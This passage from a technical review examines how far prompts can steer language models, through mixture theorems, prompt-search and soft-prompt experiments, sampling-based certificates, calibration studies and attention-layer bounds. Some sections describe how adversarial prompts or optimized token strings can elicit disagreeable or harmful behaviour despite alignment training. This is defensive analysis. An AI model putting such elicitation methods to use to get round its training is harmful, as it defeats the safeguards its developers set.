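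A limited context window causes the same problem. With an untruncated softmax, a model with a fixed window eventually settles to the same long-run frequencies, whatever it wrote at the start. If its long-run average score is positive, it therefore can't contain a component that behaves badly forever. Wolf and colleagues note that the definitions can be restricted to texts that fit in the window, but the theorem then gives a guarantee only if the required prompt fits too. At 0.01 nats per token instead of 0.5, the component in the example needs about 1,840 tokens to pass 99%, too many for a window of 1,000.

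The components may also be hard to separate. Any model is trivially a mixture of two copies of itself, but then $\beta = 0$ and no prompt favours either copy. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract real components from a model, so they used substitutes. They fine-tuned a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat to express disagreeable views and used it as $P_-$. With the original chat model as $P_+$, they estimated $\beta$ at about 20 nats per sentence. When they fed the chat model sentences sampled from the disagreeable copy, its predictions moved towards the copy's. Its replies became less agreeable after a few sentences, roughly following the predicted S-shaped curve. A standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

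These experiments show that a few sentences can change the model's behaviour sharply, but they are weaker evidence that the model is a mixture of $P_+$ and $P_-$. They use the same chat model as $P_+$ in one measurement and as the whole mixture in the other. In the theory, $P_+$ must remain distinct from $P_-$ as the prompt grows, while the mixture must converge to $P_-$.

### Do models update like this?

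If a model is a mixture of two given components, their shares must follow Bayes' rule mathematically. We need experiments to find out whether useful components exist and how fast evidence for them builds up.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured the build-up. They asked models whether various statements were something they would say, after up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted a chosen personality. They then recorded the probability of the next fitting answer. With $N$ examples in the prompt and no other intervention, their formula for the log-odds is

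$$\log\frac{w}{1-w} = b + c\,N^{1-d}$$

where $b$ is the prior log-odds and $c$ and $d$ are constants fitted to the data. With $d = 0$, every example would add the same amount, but the formula has $d > 0$, so each further example adds less than the one before. For Llama-3.1-8B, predictions from this formula, extended to include activation steering, had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out measurements, averaged over five personalities. The fit is to average behaviour on yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't show that each individual prompt follows the curve.

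If each additional token adds less evidence than the last, the user needs a longer prompt to reach the same probability. If the total evidence in the earlier example grew as $0.5\sqrt{N}$ nats instead of $0.5N$, the user would need about 1,360 tokens to pass 99% instead of 37. Wolf and colleagues cover this case in an appendix, where they let the divergence fall towards zero as a power of the prompt length and adjust the required length accordingly.

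Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a Bayesian formula to models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. On small models that they trained on artificial data, the formula extrapolated better than its rivals, but the rivals fitted the observed points about equally well, so a good fit doesn't prove that a model computes anything like Bayes' rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the training that turns the model into an assistant lowered the prior for harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to pick it up from examples. Wolf and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern in Llama 2, where their estimate of $\beta$ was five times as large for the chat model as for the model without such training. They suggest that the training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

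The strongest evidence against simple Bayesian updating comes from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024). The paper considers exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. When a Bayesian learner extends such data with its own samples, its forecast shouldn't drift on average. Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in three experiments, and the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as it should. They conclude that the Bayesian hypothesis is false. Their result rules out exact updating over exchangeable sources. It doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues' theorem, whose components may be any distributions over text, but it makes the example with a constant 0.5 nats per token an idealization.

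Even a perfect Bayesian predictor has limits. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks on sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin with a different random bias. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the ideal prediction for another head is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

A long prompt with one head in five therefore makes the predictor behave like a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. But no prompt makes it behave like someone who secretly picks either a 20% coin or an 80% coin and then keeps tossing it. That would require a belief about the bias with two peaks, at 20% and 80%, and the predictor's belief has a single peak after any sequence of tosses. In general, a prompt can select a source that training covered, but it may be unable to leave the predictor undecided among a particular set of sources, and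 it can't make the predictor imitate a source that requires substantially new behaviour.

The best prompt needn't resemble the target either. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is prompting hard?* that a sequence with 70% heads is not always the best prompt for making a predictor imitate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, because the best prompt depends on the predictor's training data. Under the formula above, for example, a prompt of three tails gives heads a probability of exactly 1/5 on the next toss, although the prompt contains no heads.

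### Searching for prompts

The theorem covers a kind of behaviour, such as disagreeableness. Bhargava and colleagues instead asked how often a short prompt can make a model produce one exact token. To turn controllability into something measurable, they define it relative to a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, each consisting of a starting text $\mathbf{x}_0$ and a target $\mathbf{y}$. A model is k–ε controllable with respect to $\mathcal{D}$ if

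$$\Pr\{\mathbf{y} \notin \mathcal{R}^k(\mathbf{x}_0)\} \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{R}^k(\mathbf{x}_0)$ is the set of outputs reachable from $\mathbf{x}_0$ with prompts of at most $k$ tokens. In words, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs are out of reach. This is weaker than ordinary controllability, which has no exceptions, and it says nothing about pairs unlike those in the dataset.

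The experiments tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on starting texts from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers placed the prompt before the starting text, and the target was the single token that the model would write next under greedy decoding. A program searched for prompts of one to ten tokens, starting with the shortest. It built the shortest prompts token by token. For longer ones, it started from a complete sequence, used the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would make the target more probable, tried some of them and kept the best.

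Bhargava and colleagues ran the search on three kinds of target:

- **The token that really came next in the article.** With 5,000 starting texts of 8 to 32 tokens, the search succeeded for over 97% of pairs on every model (97.16% on Falcon-7b).
- **The 75 tokens that the model itself considered most probable.** The search reached at least 85% of them on every model, and 89.39% on Falcon-7b. These figures rest on only 25 starting texts.
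- **Tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least probable.** On Falcon-7b, the search reached 46.43%.

Comparing the last two figures suggests that improbable tokens are harder to reach. But among the evenly drawn tokens that the search reached, initial rank was almost unrelated to the number of prompt tokens needed. Some of the least probable tokens in the vocabulary became the most probable after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. A token with a low initial probability can therefore still be reachable, which agrees with the mixture theory, where the prior matters only through its logarithm.

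A failed search doesn't prove that a target is unreachable. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens, and the program tries only a minute fraction of them. The percentages are therefore lower bounds. On the evenly drawn targets, the true figure for Falcon-7b could be anywhere from 46.43% to 100%. A researcher could determine whether any one-token prompt reaches a target by trying all 65,536. For longer prompts, a proof of unreachability has to rely on the structure of the network. Bhargava and colleagues prove one such result for a single attention layer, covered in a later section.

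These tests also use greedy decoding, so a token counts as reached when it is the most probable, even if its probability is only 0.3. A chatbot that samples at temperature 1 would choose a different token 70% of the time. If each token of a 20-token target were the most probable but had a probability of only 0.3, greedy decoding would produce the whole text, but sampling would produce it about once in 30 billion attempts. The experiments therefore support θ-reachability for θ near 1 only if the operator uses greedy decoding. A search that continued until the target's probability passed 0.95 would presumably succeed less often.

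Bhargava and colleagues leave targets longer than one token to future work. Success with one token can't simply carry over to longer targets, because there are too few prompts shorter than the target to reach more than a tiny share of the possible texts.

These percentages come from experiments on models from 2023 and don't describe the much more capable models of 2026. Cheng and colleagues, and Amo Alonso and Pavone, give newer models such as Gemma3-4B requests in ordinary language and measure a property of the whole reply. Their figures, covered in the next section, aren't comparable with these percentages because an optimized string of ten tokens can have effects that no ordinary request has.

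### Vectors in place of tokens

Someone who runs a model can supply an input vector directly instead of prompt tokens, even one that corresponds to no token in the vocabulary. Researchers call such an input a soft prompt. It gives the controller a continuous range of inputs to search with ordinary numerical optimization.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, used one to reproduce long texts. They left the model's weights fixed, placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, and optimized it to make each token of the text as probable as possible. Every text needed its own vector. They counted a length as successful if the model's top choice was correct for more than 99% of the tokens:

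| Model | Longest passage from a book or story | Longest sequence of random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 65 tokens |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 tokens | 460 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens |

The models reproduced stories published after their training as well as they reproduced older books, so they weren't just recalling texts they had memorized. The vector can also carry a sequence of random words, which knowledge of language hardly helps to predict.

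The length of text that a vector can make a model reproduce depends on how improbable the text was initially. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector lowered the surprise of a text (minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability) by about 4,900 bits for book passages and 4,500 bits for random words. The model could reproduce a text perfectly if the text's initial surprise was below the model's limit for this reduction. Random words reach the limit at a shorter length because each one is more surprising. The limit grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and with 16 vectors Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

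These results are consistent with the counting limit because a vector can contain far more information than a real token. A single token from a vocabulary of 128,256 can select at most 128,256 different texts, or about 17 bits of choice. A vector of 2,048 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{32768}$ possible values. That is enough in principle to select any sequence of 1,931 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B reached about a quarter of this length on book passages.

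Kuratov and colleagues checked each token after giving the model the correct earlier ones. If every token is correct, greedy decoding reproduces the text. At 99% accuracy, however, up to 15 of the 1,568 tokens could be wrong, and in free generation an early mistake would change the context for everything after it. The most likely token also needn't have a probability near 1, so, as in the search experiments, success under greedy decoding doesn't establish almost-certain reachability under sampling.

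A fair comparison between vectors and tokens requires the best possible token prompt, which is normally impossible to find. Genewein and colleagues could find it because their networks, which predicted coin tosses, had only two tokens, so there were just 64 possible six-token prompts. By testing all 64, they proved that no six-token prompt could make the network predict a coin with a 20% chance of heads as well as possible, although six optimized vectors did.

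For the target that mixes a 20% coin with an 80% coin, six vectors improved the predictions but didn't make them optimal, and increasing the number to 25 didn't help. Fine-tuning the network's weights succeeded. Vectors also worked surprisingly well on an untrained transformer with random weights, so what a network can do when given vectors is poor evidence of what it has learned, or of what a user who can only type could get from it.

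### Transformers built to follow any program

A separate line of work asks what prompting could achieve with the most favourable network. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that one fixed transformer can compute every computable function if it gets the right prompt. In symbols, with $\Gamma$ for the transformer, $\varphi$ for the function, $\pi$ for the prompt and $x$ for the function's input:

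$$\exists\,\Gamma \;\; \forall\,\varphi \;\; \exists\,\pi \;\; \forall\,x: \quad \Gamma \text{ answers } \varphi(x) \text{ when given } \pi \text{ followed by } x$$

The prompt may depend on the function but not on the input, so it can't just list the answers.

Qiu and colleagues build $\Gamma$ by hand as an interpreter that runs the program given in the prompt. The program is written for a simple computer with two infinite tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction moves along a tape, writes a digit, or jumps to another instruction depending on whether the current digit is 0 or 1. The transformer carries out one instruction at a time and writes a record of each step into its context. It uses this record to compute the tapes' current contents and the next instruction. When the program stops, the transformer writes the answer between two markers. The construction uses a vocabulary of 23 tokens.

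For any string of zeros and ones, some function ignores its input and always returns that string. A suitable prompt therefore makes $\Gamma$ produce the string with certainty, whatever text follows the prompt, so every such string is a reachable answer. The counting limit still restricts how short the prompt can be. With 23 tokens to choose from, most strings of 1,000 digits need a prompt of at least 221 tokens.

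The theorem begins with "there exists a transformer", so it gives no information about any particular trained model. Qiu and colleagues choose the weights, assume exact arithmetic, and replace the softmax in attention with a rule that uses only the highest-scoring positions. They also let the record of steps grow as long as the computation requires, whereas a real model has a fixed window and loses the beginning of a long record.

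Genewein and colleagues claim that prompts can't teach a predictor substantially new tasks. This is compatible with $\Gamma$ being a transformer that can do anything, because $\Gamma$ already contains the machinery to run every program, so no task is new to it. A trained model falls somewhere between $\Gamma$ and the coin-tossing predictor, and neither proof determines where.

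## Measuring controllability by sampling conversations

Automatic prompt search looks for the one input that works best, whereas Cheng and colleagues study something closer to ordinary use. Their open-source toolkit, GenCtrl, runs thousands of conversations with a model, scores the replies and records which scores appear. With enough conversations, this gives a statistical guarantee, for any model, about the scores that never appear. However, the guarantee is narrower than the word "unreachable" suggests, and one of the two theorems behind it has a gap.

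### From conversations to reachable sets

A formality score can be any number between 0 and 1, but a model can write only countably many texts, so most exact scores are out of reach for trivial reasons. Cheng and colleagues therefore allow an error of γ. The γ-quantized reachable set after $t$ turns from a starting text $x_0$ is

$$\mathcal{R}^\gamma(x_0,t) = \{\tilde{y} : |y_t - \tilde{y}| \leq \gamma \text{ for some inputs } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\}$$

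where $y_t$ is the score of the model's reply at turn $t$. If some sequence of inputs produces a score of 0.62 and γ is 0.1, every value from 0.52 to 0.72 belongs to the set.

Sampling can't prove that no input reaches a given score, so the method also needs a probability threshold, $p$. The experimenter divides the range of scores into $N$ bins of width γ and chooses a probability distribution over inputs. A bin counts as reached from $x_0$ if a conversation with inputs drawn from this distribution ends in it with probability at least $p$.

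Finally, let $\mu(b)$ be the share of starting texts from which bin $b$ is reached. The α-controllable set contains the bins that nearly all starting texts reach:

$$\mathcal{C}^\alpha = \{b : \mu(b) \geq 1-\alpha\}$$

With α = 0.1, a bin must be reached from at least 90% of starting texts, though the texts can differ from bin to bin.

### How many conversations are enough

Theorem 1 concerns a single starting text. Suppose the experimenter runs $m$ independent conversations from it, with

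$$m \geq \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta_R$, the conversations hit every bin that has probability $p$ or more. All $m$ conversations miss any given one of these bins with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the probability that the conversations miss at least one is at most $N(1-p)^m$, which the formula makes no larger than $\delta_R$.

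The bound holds for any bin probabilities. The model's weights, architecture and behaviour over time affect the result only through those probabilities, so the argument doesn't use them.

With 10 bins, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta_R = 0.05$, the formula gives 104 conversations. Cheng and colleagues checked this case on Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 replies to approximate the true distribution. Over 200 repetitions, a sample size of 104 met the guarantee, and about 40 would have been enough.

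Rare outcomes require many more samples, because the required number grows roughly as $1/p$. In one worked example, Cheng and colleagues test for toxicity scores in eight bins with $p = 0.001$ and $\delta_R = 0.05$, and give the required number as 2,204. The formula gives 5,073; the smaller figure seems to come from using a base-10 logarithm in the numerator. With 2,204 samples, the guaranteed confidence is only 12%.

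Theorem 2 covers many starting texts. The method estimates a reachable set for each of $k$ randomly chosen texts and keeps only the values that appear in all of them. If

$$k \geq \frac{\log(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

then, according to the theorem, the values wrongly kept have a total μ below ε, with probability at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$.

For α = 0.1 and ε = $\delta_C$ = 0.05, this requires 57 starting texts. All 57 estimates have to be right, so if each can fail with probability 0.05, the joint confidence is $0.95^{58}$, or about 5%. Lowering the failure rate per text to 0.001 raises the joint confidence to about 90%. This increases the number of conversations per text from 104 to 180, for a total of 10,260. The toolkit chooses the failure rates automatically to keep this total small.

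Theorem 2 is false as stated. Its proof treats each estimated reachable set as exact, but Theorem 1 guarantees only that the samples include every bin whose probability is at least $p$, not that they exclude rarer ones. Suppose half of all starting texts lead to some bin with probability 0.06 and the other half with probability 0.04. With $p = 0.05$, only half the texts count as reaching the bin, so it doesn't belong in the 0.1-controllable set. But 180 conversations from either kind of text will almost always hit it, so it remains in the intersection of all 57 estimated sets with probability 98%.

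A weaker claim does hold. In the 10-bin example, we can be 97.5% confident that, for every surviving bin, a new batch of 180 conversations from a new random starting text would hit that bin with probability at least 90%.

The method can also leave out values that belong in the set, although Cheng and colleagues state that it has no false negatives. For example, if 95% of starting texts reach a bin and the rest never do, the bin belongs in the 0.1-controllable set, but it remains after 57 intersections only about 5% of the time.

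### The formality experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested three small chat models: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. The starting texts were conversation openings unrelated to the task, written by another model. In each conversation, a program drew a random target between 0 and 1 and asked for a story with that formality score. A trained classifier scored the reply. If the score missed the target, an automatic message stated whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and actual scores. This went on for up to five turns, with greedy decoding. The program used 61 starting texts and 204 conversations from each, or 12,444 for each model and type of prompt.

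When the first request contained no examples, none of the models covered the whole range within five turns, though coverage grew from turn to turn. All three tended to be too formal. When the request included five short examples, ranging from "hey man how's it goin" (0% formal) to "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" (100%), Cheng and colleagues measured full coverage for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B and 57% for SmolLM3-3B. The first two models covered more of the range after one turn with examples than after five turns of feedback without them, while SmolLM3-3B covered more after the five turns of feedback.

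Five scores (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) from every starting text are enough for full coverage, because each observed score counts for everything within 0.1 of it.

With feedback, the models also often overshot the target instead of settling on it as a good controller would, most visibly Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with five examples. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B was asked for 96.31% and wrote a long passage that scored 99.72%. After the first correction, it instead wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once.", which scored 99.64%. After each of the next two corrections, it changed only the end of that sentence, scoring 99.62% and then 99.64%. All four scores are within the 0.1 tolerance, so they count as successes for coverage. In another conversation, a single correction moved Qwen3-4B's score from 12.27% to 25.24%, against a target of 25.65%.

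Coverage of the formality range kept growing with model size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompted without examples. Accuracy improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then levelled off. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average. Cheng and colleagues compare this with 0.33 for random scores, but a model that always wrote at formality 0.5 would also miss by 0.25 on average.

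### Other text tasks

The same three models also had to write a sentence with a given average word length, a string with a given number of characters, and an even or odd number. The table shows how much of each range the estimated controllable set covered after five turns when the request included five examples. Figures in brackets are for random sampling instead of greedy decoding.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
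|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 1 | 57% (68%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% (51%) | 7% (9%) | 61% (64%) |
| String length, 1 to 10 characters | 40% (40%) | 50% (50%) | 80% (80%) |
| Even or odd number | 0% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 50% (100%) |

Success on one task didn't predict success on another. Qwen3-4B was perfect on even and odd numbers but covered only 7% of the word lengths, often falling back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. The prompt may be partly responsible, because four of its five examples average between 3 and 4 letters per word, and the fifth, "Stop redistribution!", is listed as averaging 10 when the average is 9.

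SmolLM3-3B's score of 0% on even and odd numbers is also misleading, because the model usually gave the right kind of number. The test used only two conversations from each of the 61 starting texts, and it excludes a value if even one text fails to produce it. Two failed conversations out of 122 could therefore give a score of 0%, and one could explain Gemma3-4B's 50%.

Cheng and colleagues list a threshold $p$ of 5% for all their experiments, which is too high for word length. The range has 80 bins, so a model that follows every request exactly, and receives evenly spread requests, ends up in each bin only 1.25% of the time. At most 20 bins can each have a probability of at least 5% from any one starting text, so by the formal definition the 0.1-controllable set can contain at most 22 of the 80 bins, or 28%. The estimate for Gemma3-4B reaches 61% only because it includes a margin around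 every observed value and also counts values rarer than $p$.

### Most starting texts instead of all

Amo Alonso and Pavone define the λ-robust reachable set as the values attainable from at least a share $1-\lambda$ of starting contexts. This is nearly the same definition as the α-controllable set, with λ in place of α and without the threshold $p$. In their estimate, however, they keep a value if at least a share $1-\lambda$ of the sampled contexts reach it, whereas Cheng and colleagues remove a value if even one sampled context fails to reach it.

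With λ = 0.1 and 57 contexts, a value now needs 52 successes to pass. A value that 95% of contexts reach passes with probability 94%, up from 5% under the strict rule. But Amo Alonso and Pavone keep the sample-size formula that Cheng and colleagues derived for the strict rule, and it no longer limits how often a value is wrongly included. A value that only 89% of contexts reach should be left out, but it passes with probability 39%, compared with about 1 in 800 under the strict rule. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, requires about 1,200 contexts to estimate the shares for 10 bins to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

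Amo Alonso and Pavone illustrate the method with Cheng and colleagues' result for Gemma3-4B prompted without examples, where the controllable set covers barely half the range after five turns. They conclude that no admissible sequence of interventions can bring the model's output into the rest of the range. They propose such certificates as a tool for regulators, partly because a certificate "holds independent of any particular prompt distribution". Theorem 1 does work for any distribution, but a result obtained with it depends on the distribution used. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't transfer to a different distribution of inputs or starting texts.

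### What "unreachable" means here

If the samples miss a value, then with high confidence its probability is below $p$ under the chosen distribution of prompts, but it may still be easy to reach. In the formality test, the prompts all come from one template with a random number in it. Suppose a model writes a moderately formal story only when the number is between 0.49 and 0.52. That happens in 3% of requests, which is below the 5% threshold, so the value may count as unreachable even though anyone who asks for 0.50 gets it every time. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input reaches the requested scores, including those near 0 and 1.

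Control can look fragile here even though Bhargava and colleagues' search program succeeded for over 97% of the tokens that actually came next, largely because the strings it finds have practically no chance of turning up in a sample of ordinary requests. Like prompt search, sampled conversations give a lower bound on the reachable set, but they also give an upper bound on how often values missing from the sample occur in similar conversations. That upper bound is useful to someone who expects ordinary users, but it offers no protection against an attacker with a search program.

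The two experiments also count successes differently. Bhargava and colleagues report an average over pairs of starting text and target, whereas GenCtrl requires success from every sampled starting text. If a target were reachable from each text with probability 0.97, independently, it would be reachable from all 61 texts only 16% of the time.

Under random sampling, a value can also meet the threshold without any prompt producing it with near certainty. The value is θ-reachable for θ = $p$, because at least one prompt must do as well as the average, but $p$ may be only 5%. All the variety in the outputs can even come from the model's own randomness. For example, a program that ignored the user and wrote random integers would count as fully controllable for even and odd numbers.

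### Getting the value that was asked for

A model can be controllable without being calibrated. It is controllable if every value can be reached by some request, and calibrated if asking for a value produces that value. A thermostat with its scale printed backwards can still produce every temperature, but a user who sets it to 15 degrees may get 25. When random sampling raised all three models to full coverage of even and odd numbers, their accuracy got worse. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of image generators, two models covered the full range of colour saturation, although the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

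Correlation can also hide poor calibration. If a model makes half of every requested change, the correlation is perfect but every result falls short. *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026) reports that tuned models changed emotional intensity in the right direction, but by far less than requested. Training them on more extreme targets, with a larger and more varied pool of sampled replies, increased their response to requests for positive or negative emotion by about 54%.

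Cheng and colleagues tested language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Amo Alonso and Pavone tested none larger. Evidence on larger and commercial models comes from other methods and mostly concerns calibration. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku instructions to change a resource allocation, varying only the word for the size of the change. The ten words tested produced only five different median amounts, and the four weakest all produced the same one. When the prompt included the current allocation, that allocation explained about 78% of the variation in the answers, and the choice of word explained about 8%.

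Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts with changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, they separate miscalibration from side effects. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. The side-effect score is the movement in other directions, divided by the total movement. Suppose a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and nothing else to change, but difficulty rises by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. The miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The total movement is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the side-effect score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

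Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Some error is inevitable because the prompts used vague words such as "slightly". Side effects remained large even for the best model on this measure, Llama 3.3 70B, which had a median score of 0.718. Neither larger nor newer models had a meaningfully lower total error. Larger models aren't better at every kind of control. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether 25 models could change their own activations on request, and found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored highest and that scores didn't follow parameter count.

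In Chang and colleagues' tests, rewording the request, for instance by telling the model to leave everything else alone, didn't solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the one closest to the goal did reduce the error. The models could therefore produce better rewrites than they usually did in response to a single request, but finding them took many attempts and a program to score the results.

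## Limits set by the attention and output layers

Bhargava and colleagues prove that some outputs of a single attention layer are unreachable by bounding how far a given number of prompt tokens can move the layer's output. The output layer, which turns the last hidden state into logits, also limits reachability. A long stack of attention layers does too, at least in idealized models.

### One attention layer

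Suppose a text contains $m$ fixed tokens and $k$ control tokens, which the user chooses. At position $i$, the attention layer compares token $i$ with every token $j$ and computes a positive number $a_{ij}$, the exponential of a matching score. Each token $j$ also has a value vector $v_j$. The output at position $i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the $a_{ij}$.

Let $g_i$ be the sum of the $a_{ij}$ over the fixed tokens and $h_i$ their sum over the control tokens. Let $F_i$ be the output that the layer would produce with no control tokens at all. For a fixed token $i$, the actual output is then

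$$Y_i = \frac{g_i F_i + \sum_{j\ \text{control}} a_{ij} v_j}{g_i + h_i}$$

The user wants $Y_i$ to equal a target vector. Split every vector into a part along the target and a part orthogonal to it, marked ⊥. If the output equals the target, its orthogonal part is zero, so the control tokens have to cancel whatever the fixed tokens contribute in those directions:

$$\sum_{j\ \text{control}} a_{ij} v_{j,\perp} = -\,g_i F_{i,\perp}$$

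The left side can only be so long. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Write $\sigma_v$, $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_{\text{key}}$ for the largest singular values of the three weight matrices that compute the values and the two sides of each matching score (the "queries" and "keys"). Let $M_u$ and $M_x$ be the greatest lengths of the control and fixed tokens' input vectors, and $d_{\text{key}}$ the number of entries in a key. Then no control token's value vector is longer than $\sigma_v M_u$, and none of its weights exceeds $e^\alpha$, where

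$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\,\sigma_{\text{key}}\,M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}$$

With $k$ control tokens, the left side is at most $k e^\alpha \sigma_v M_u$ long. This gives Bhargava and colleagues' self-attention control theorem: no choice of $k$ control tokens reaches the target if, for at least one fixed token $i$,

$$\|F_{i,\perp}\| > k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}\,\sigma_v M_u}{g_i}$$

If $g_i = e^2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma_v M_u = 1$, each control token contributes at most $e/e^2 \approx 0.37$. If the fixed tokens leave an orthogonal part of length 1, two control tokens can cancel at most 0.74 of it, so no two-token prompt can reach the target. With three tokens the limit is 1.10, so the theorem no longer rules out the target.

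That doesn't make the target reachable, because the theorem compares only lengths. The three tokens' value vectors might all point in the wrong direction. The theorem also ignores the part along the target. A weighted average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so a target ten times as long as every value vector is unreachable. But if that target points in the same direction as $F_i$, the orthogonal part is zero and the theorem doesn't exclude it.

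The proof allows any control vectors up to length $M_u$, so it covers soft prompts as well as real tokens, but it applies only to one attention head in one layer. A transformer also adds each layer's input to its output (the residual connection) and then passes the result through a feed-forward block, which transforms each vector separately. In the first layer, the residual connection only adds a constant at each fixed position, which amounts to shifting the target. The feed-forward block is harder to include because it is nonlinear. From the second layer on, the vectors at the "fixed" positions already depend on the control tokens, so the split into a fixed part and a controlled part no longer holds. Bhargava and colleagues leave complete transformer blocks as an open problem.

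The factor $e^\alpha$ can also be so large that the theorem excludes no targets. Suppose control and fixed vectors have the same maximum length. Since $\|F_{i,\perp}\|$ is at most $\sigma_v M_x$, the theorem can exclude a target only if $k e^\alpha < g_i$. If most matching scores are near zero, $g_i$ is about $m$. With 1,000 fixed tokens and $\alpha = 5$, the theorem can then exclude targets only for prompts of up to six tokens, and with $\alpha = 7$ it can't exclude any. Realistic vector sizes make $\alpha$ much larger. A vector with 4,096 entries of size about 1 has length 64, so even if the query and key matrices don't stretch vectors, $d_{\text{key}} = 128$ gives $\alpha \approx 362$ and $e^\alpha \approx 10^{157}$. Actual scores stay far below this worst case, so a useful bound for a trained model would have to use the scores that occur in it.

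### Tokens that can never come first

The output layer gives every token $t$ in the vocabulary an output vector $w_t$. Without bias terms, the token's logit is the inner product $w_t \cdot h$ with the last hidden state $h$. Take three tokens whose output vectors are the single numbers −1, 0 and 1. If $h$ is positive, the third token has the highest logit, and if $h$ is negative, the first does. At $h = 0$ all three tie. The middle token never wins outright, and its probability at temperature 1,

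$$\frac{1}{e^{-h} + 1 + e^{h}}$$

never exceeds one third.

No prompt can make a token almost certain if its output vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' output vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them. This holds in any number of dimensions. Such a vector is a weighted average of other output vectors, so the token's logit is the same weighted average of their logits and can't exceed the largest of them. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that some other token always has at least as high a probability, so the interior token's probability never exceeds one half.

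A bias term, a constant that the model adds to a token's logit, can change this. If the middle token in the example has a bias of 5, its probability at $h = 0$ is 0.99. A very negative bias can make a token unreachable unless the hidden state is implausibly large.

Demeter and colleagues looked for interior words in small recurrent networks trained on Wikipedia text. In one model with 100-dimensional vectors, they measured the highest probability each word reached anywhere in the training text. The 500 interior words with the highest values averaged 8.6%, against 92.9% for the corresponding words outside the interior set. Their counts of interior words, about 2,000 to 6,000 per model, are less informative because the detection method was approximate and they tuned it to classify at least 1,000 words as interior.

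Token $t$ can have the highest logit exactly when some $h$ satisfies $(w_i - w_t)\cdot h + b_i - b_t < 0$ for every other token $i$, where the $b$'s are the biases. A linear program either finds such an $h$ or proves that there is none. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) combined this test with a faster search and ran it on 150 public models. None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had a token that could never have the highest logit. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did. All thirteen had bias terms, and the tokens were mostly stray characters and rare word fragments. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same check on two more transformer language models and found no such tokens.

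These models are small by current standards, but blocked tokens become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. With 10,000 randomly chosen output vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no blocked tokens beyond about 30 dimensions, and language models have hundreds or thousands. Blocked tokens are therefore unlikely to explain why Bhargava and colleagues' search missed more than half of the evenly drawn targets. Apart from the search's limits, a more plausible explanation is that no short prompt produces a suitable $h$.

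The output layer restricts the full ranking of tokens by probability more than it restricts which token ranks first. For example, four tokens can be ranked in 24 ways, but two-dimensional output vectors without biases allow only 12 of them. Producing a particular next-token distribution is therefore subject to limits that don't apply to making a particular token the most probable.

### Texts that need more precision than the network has

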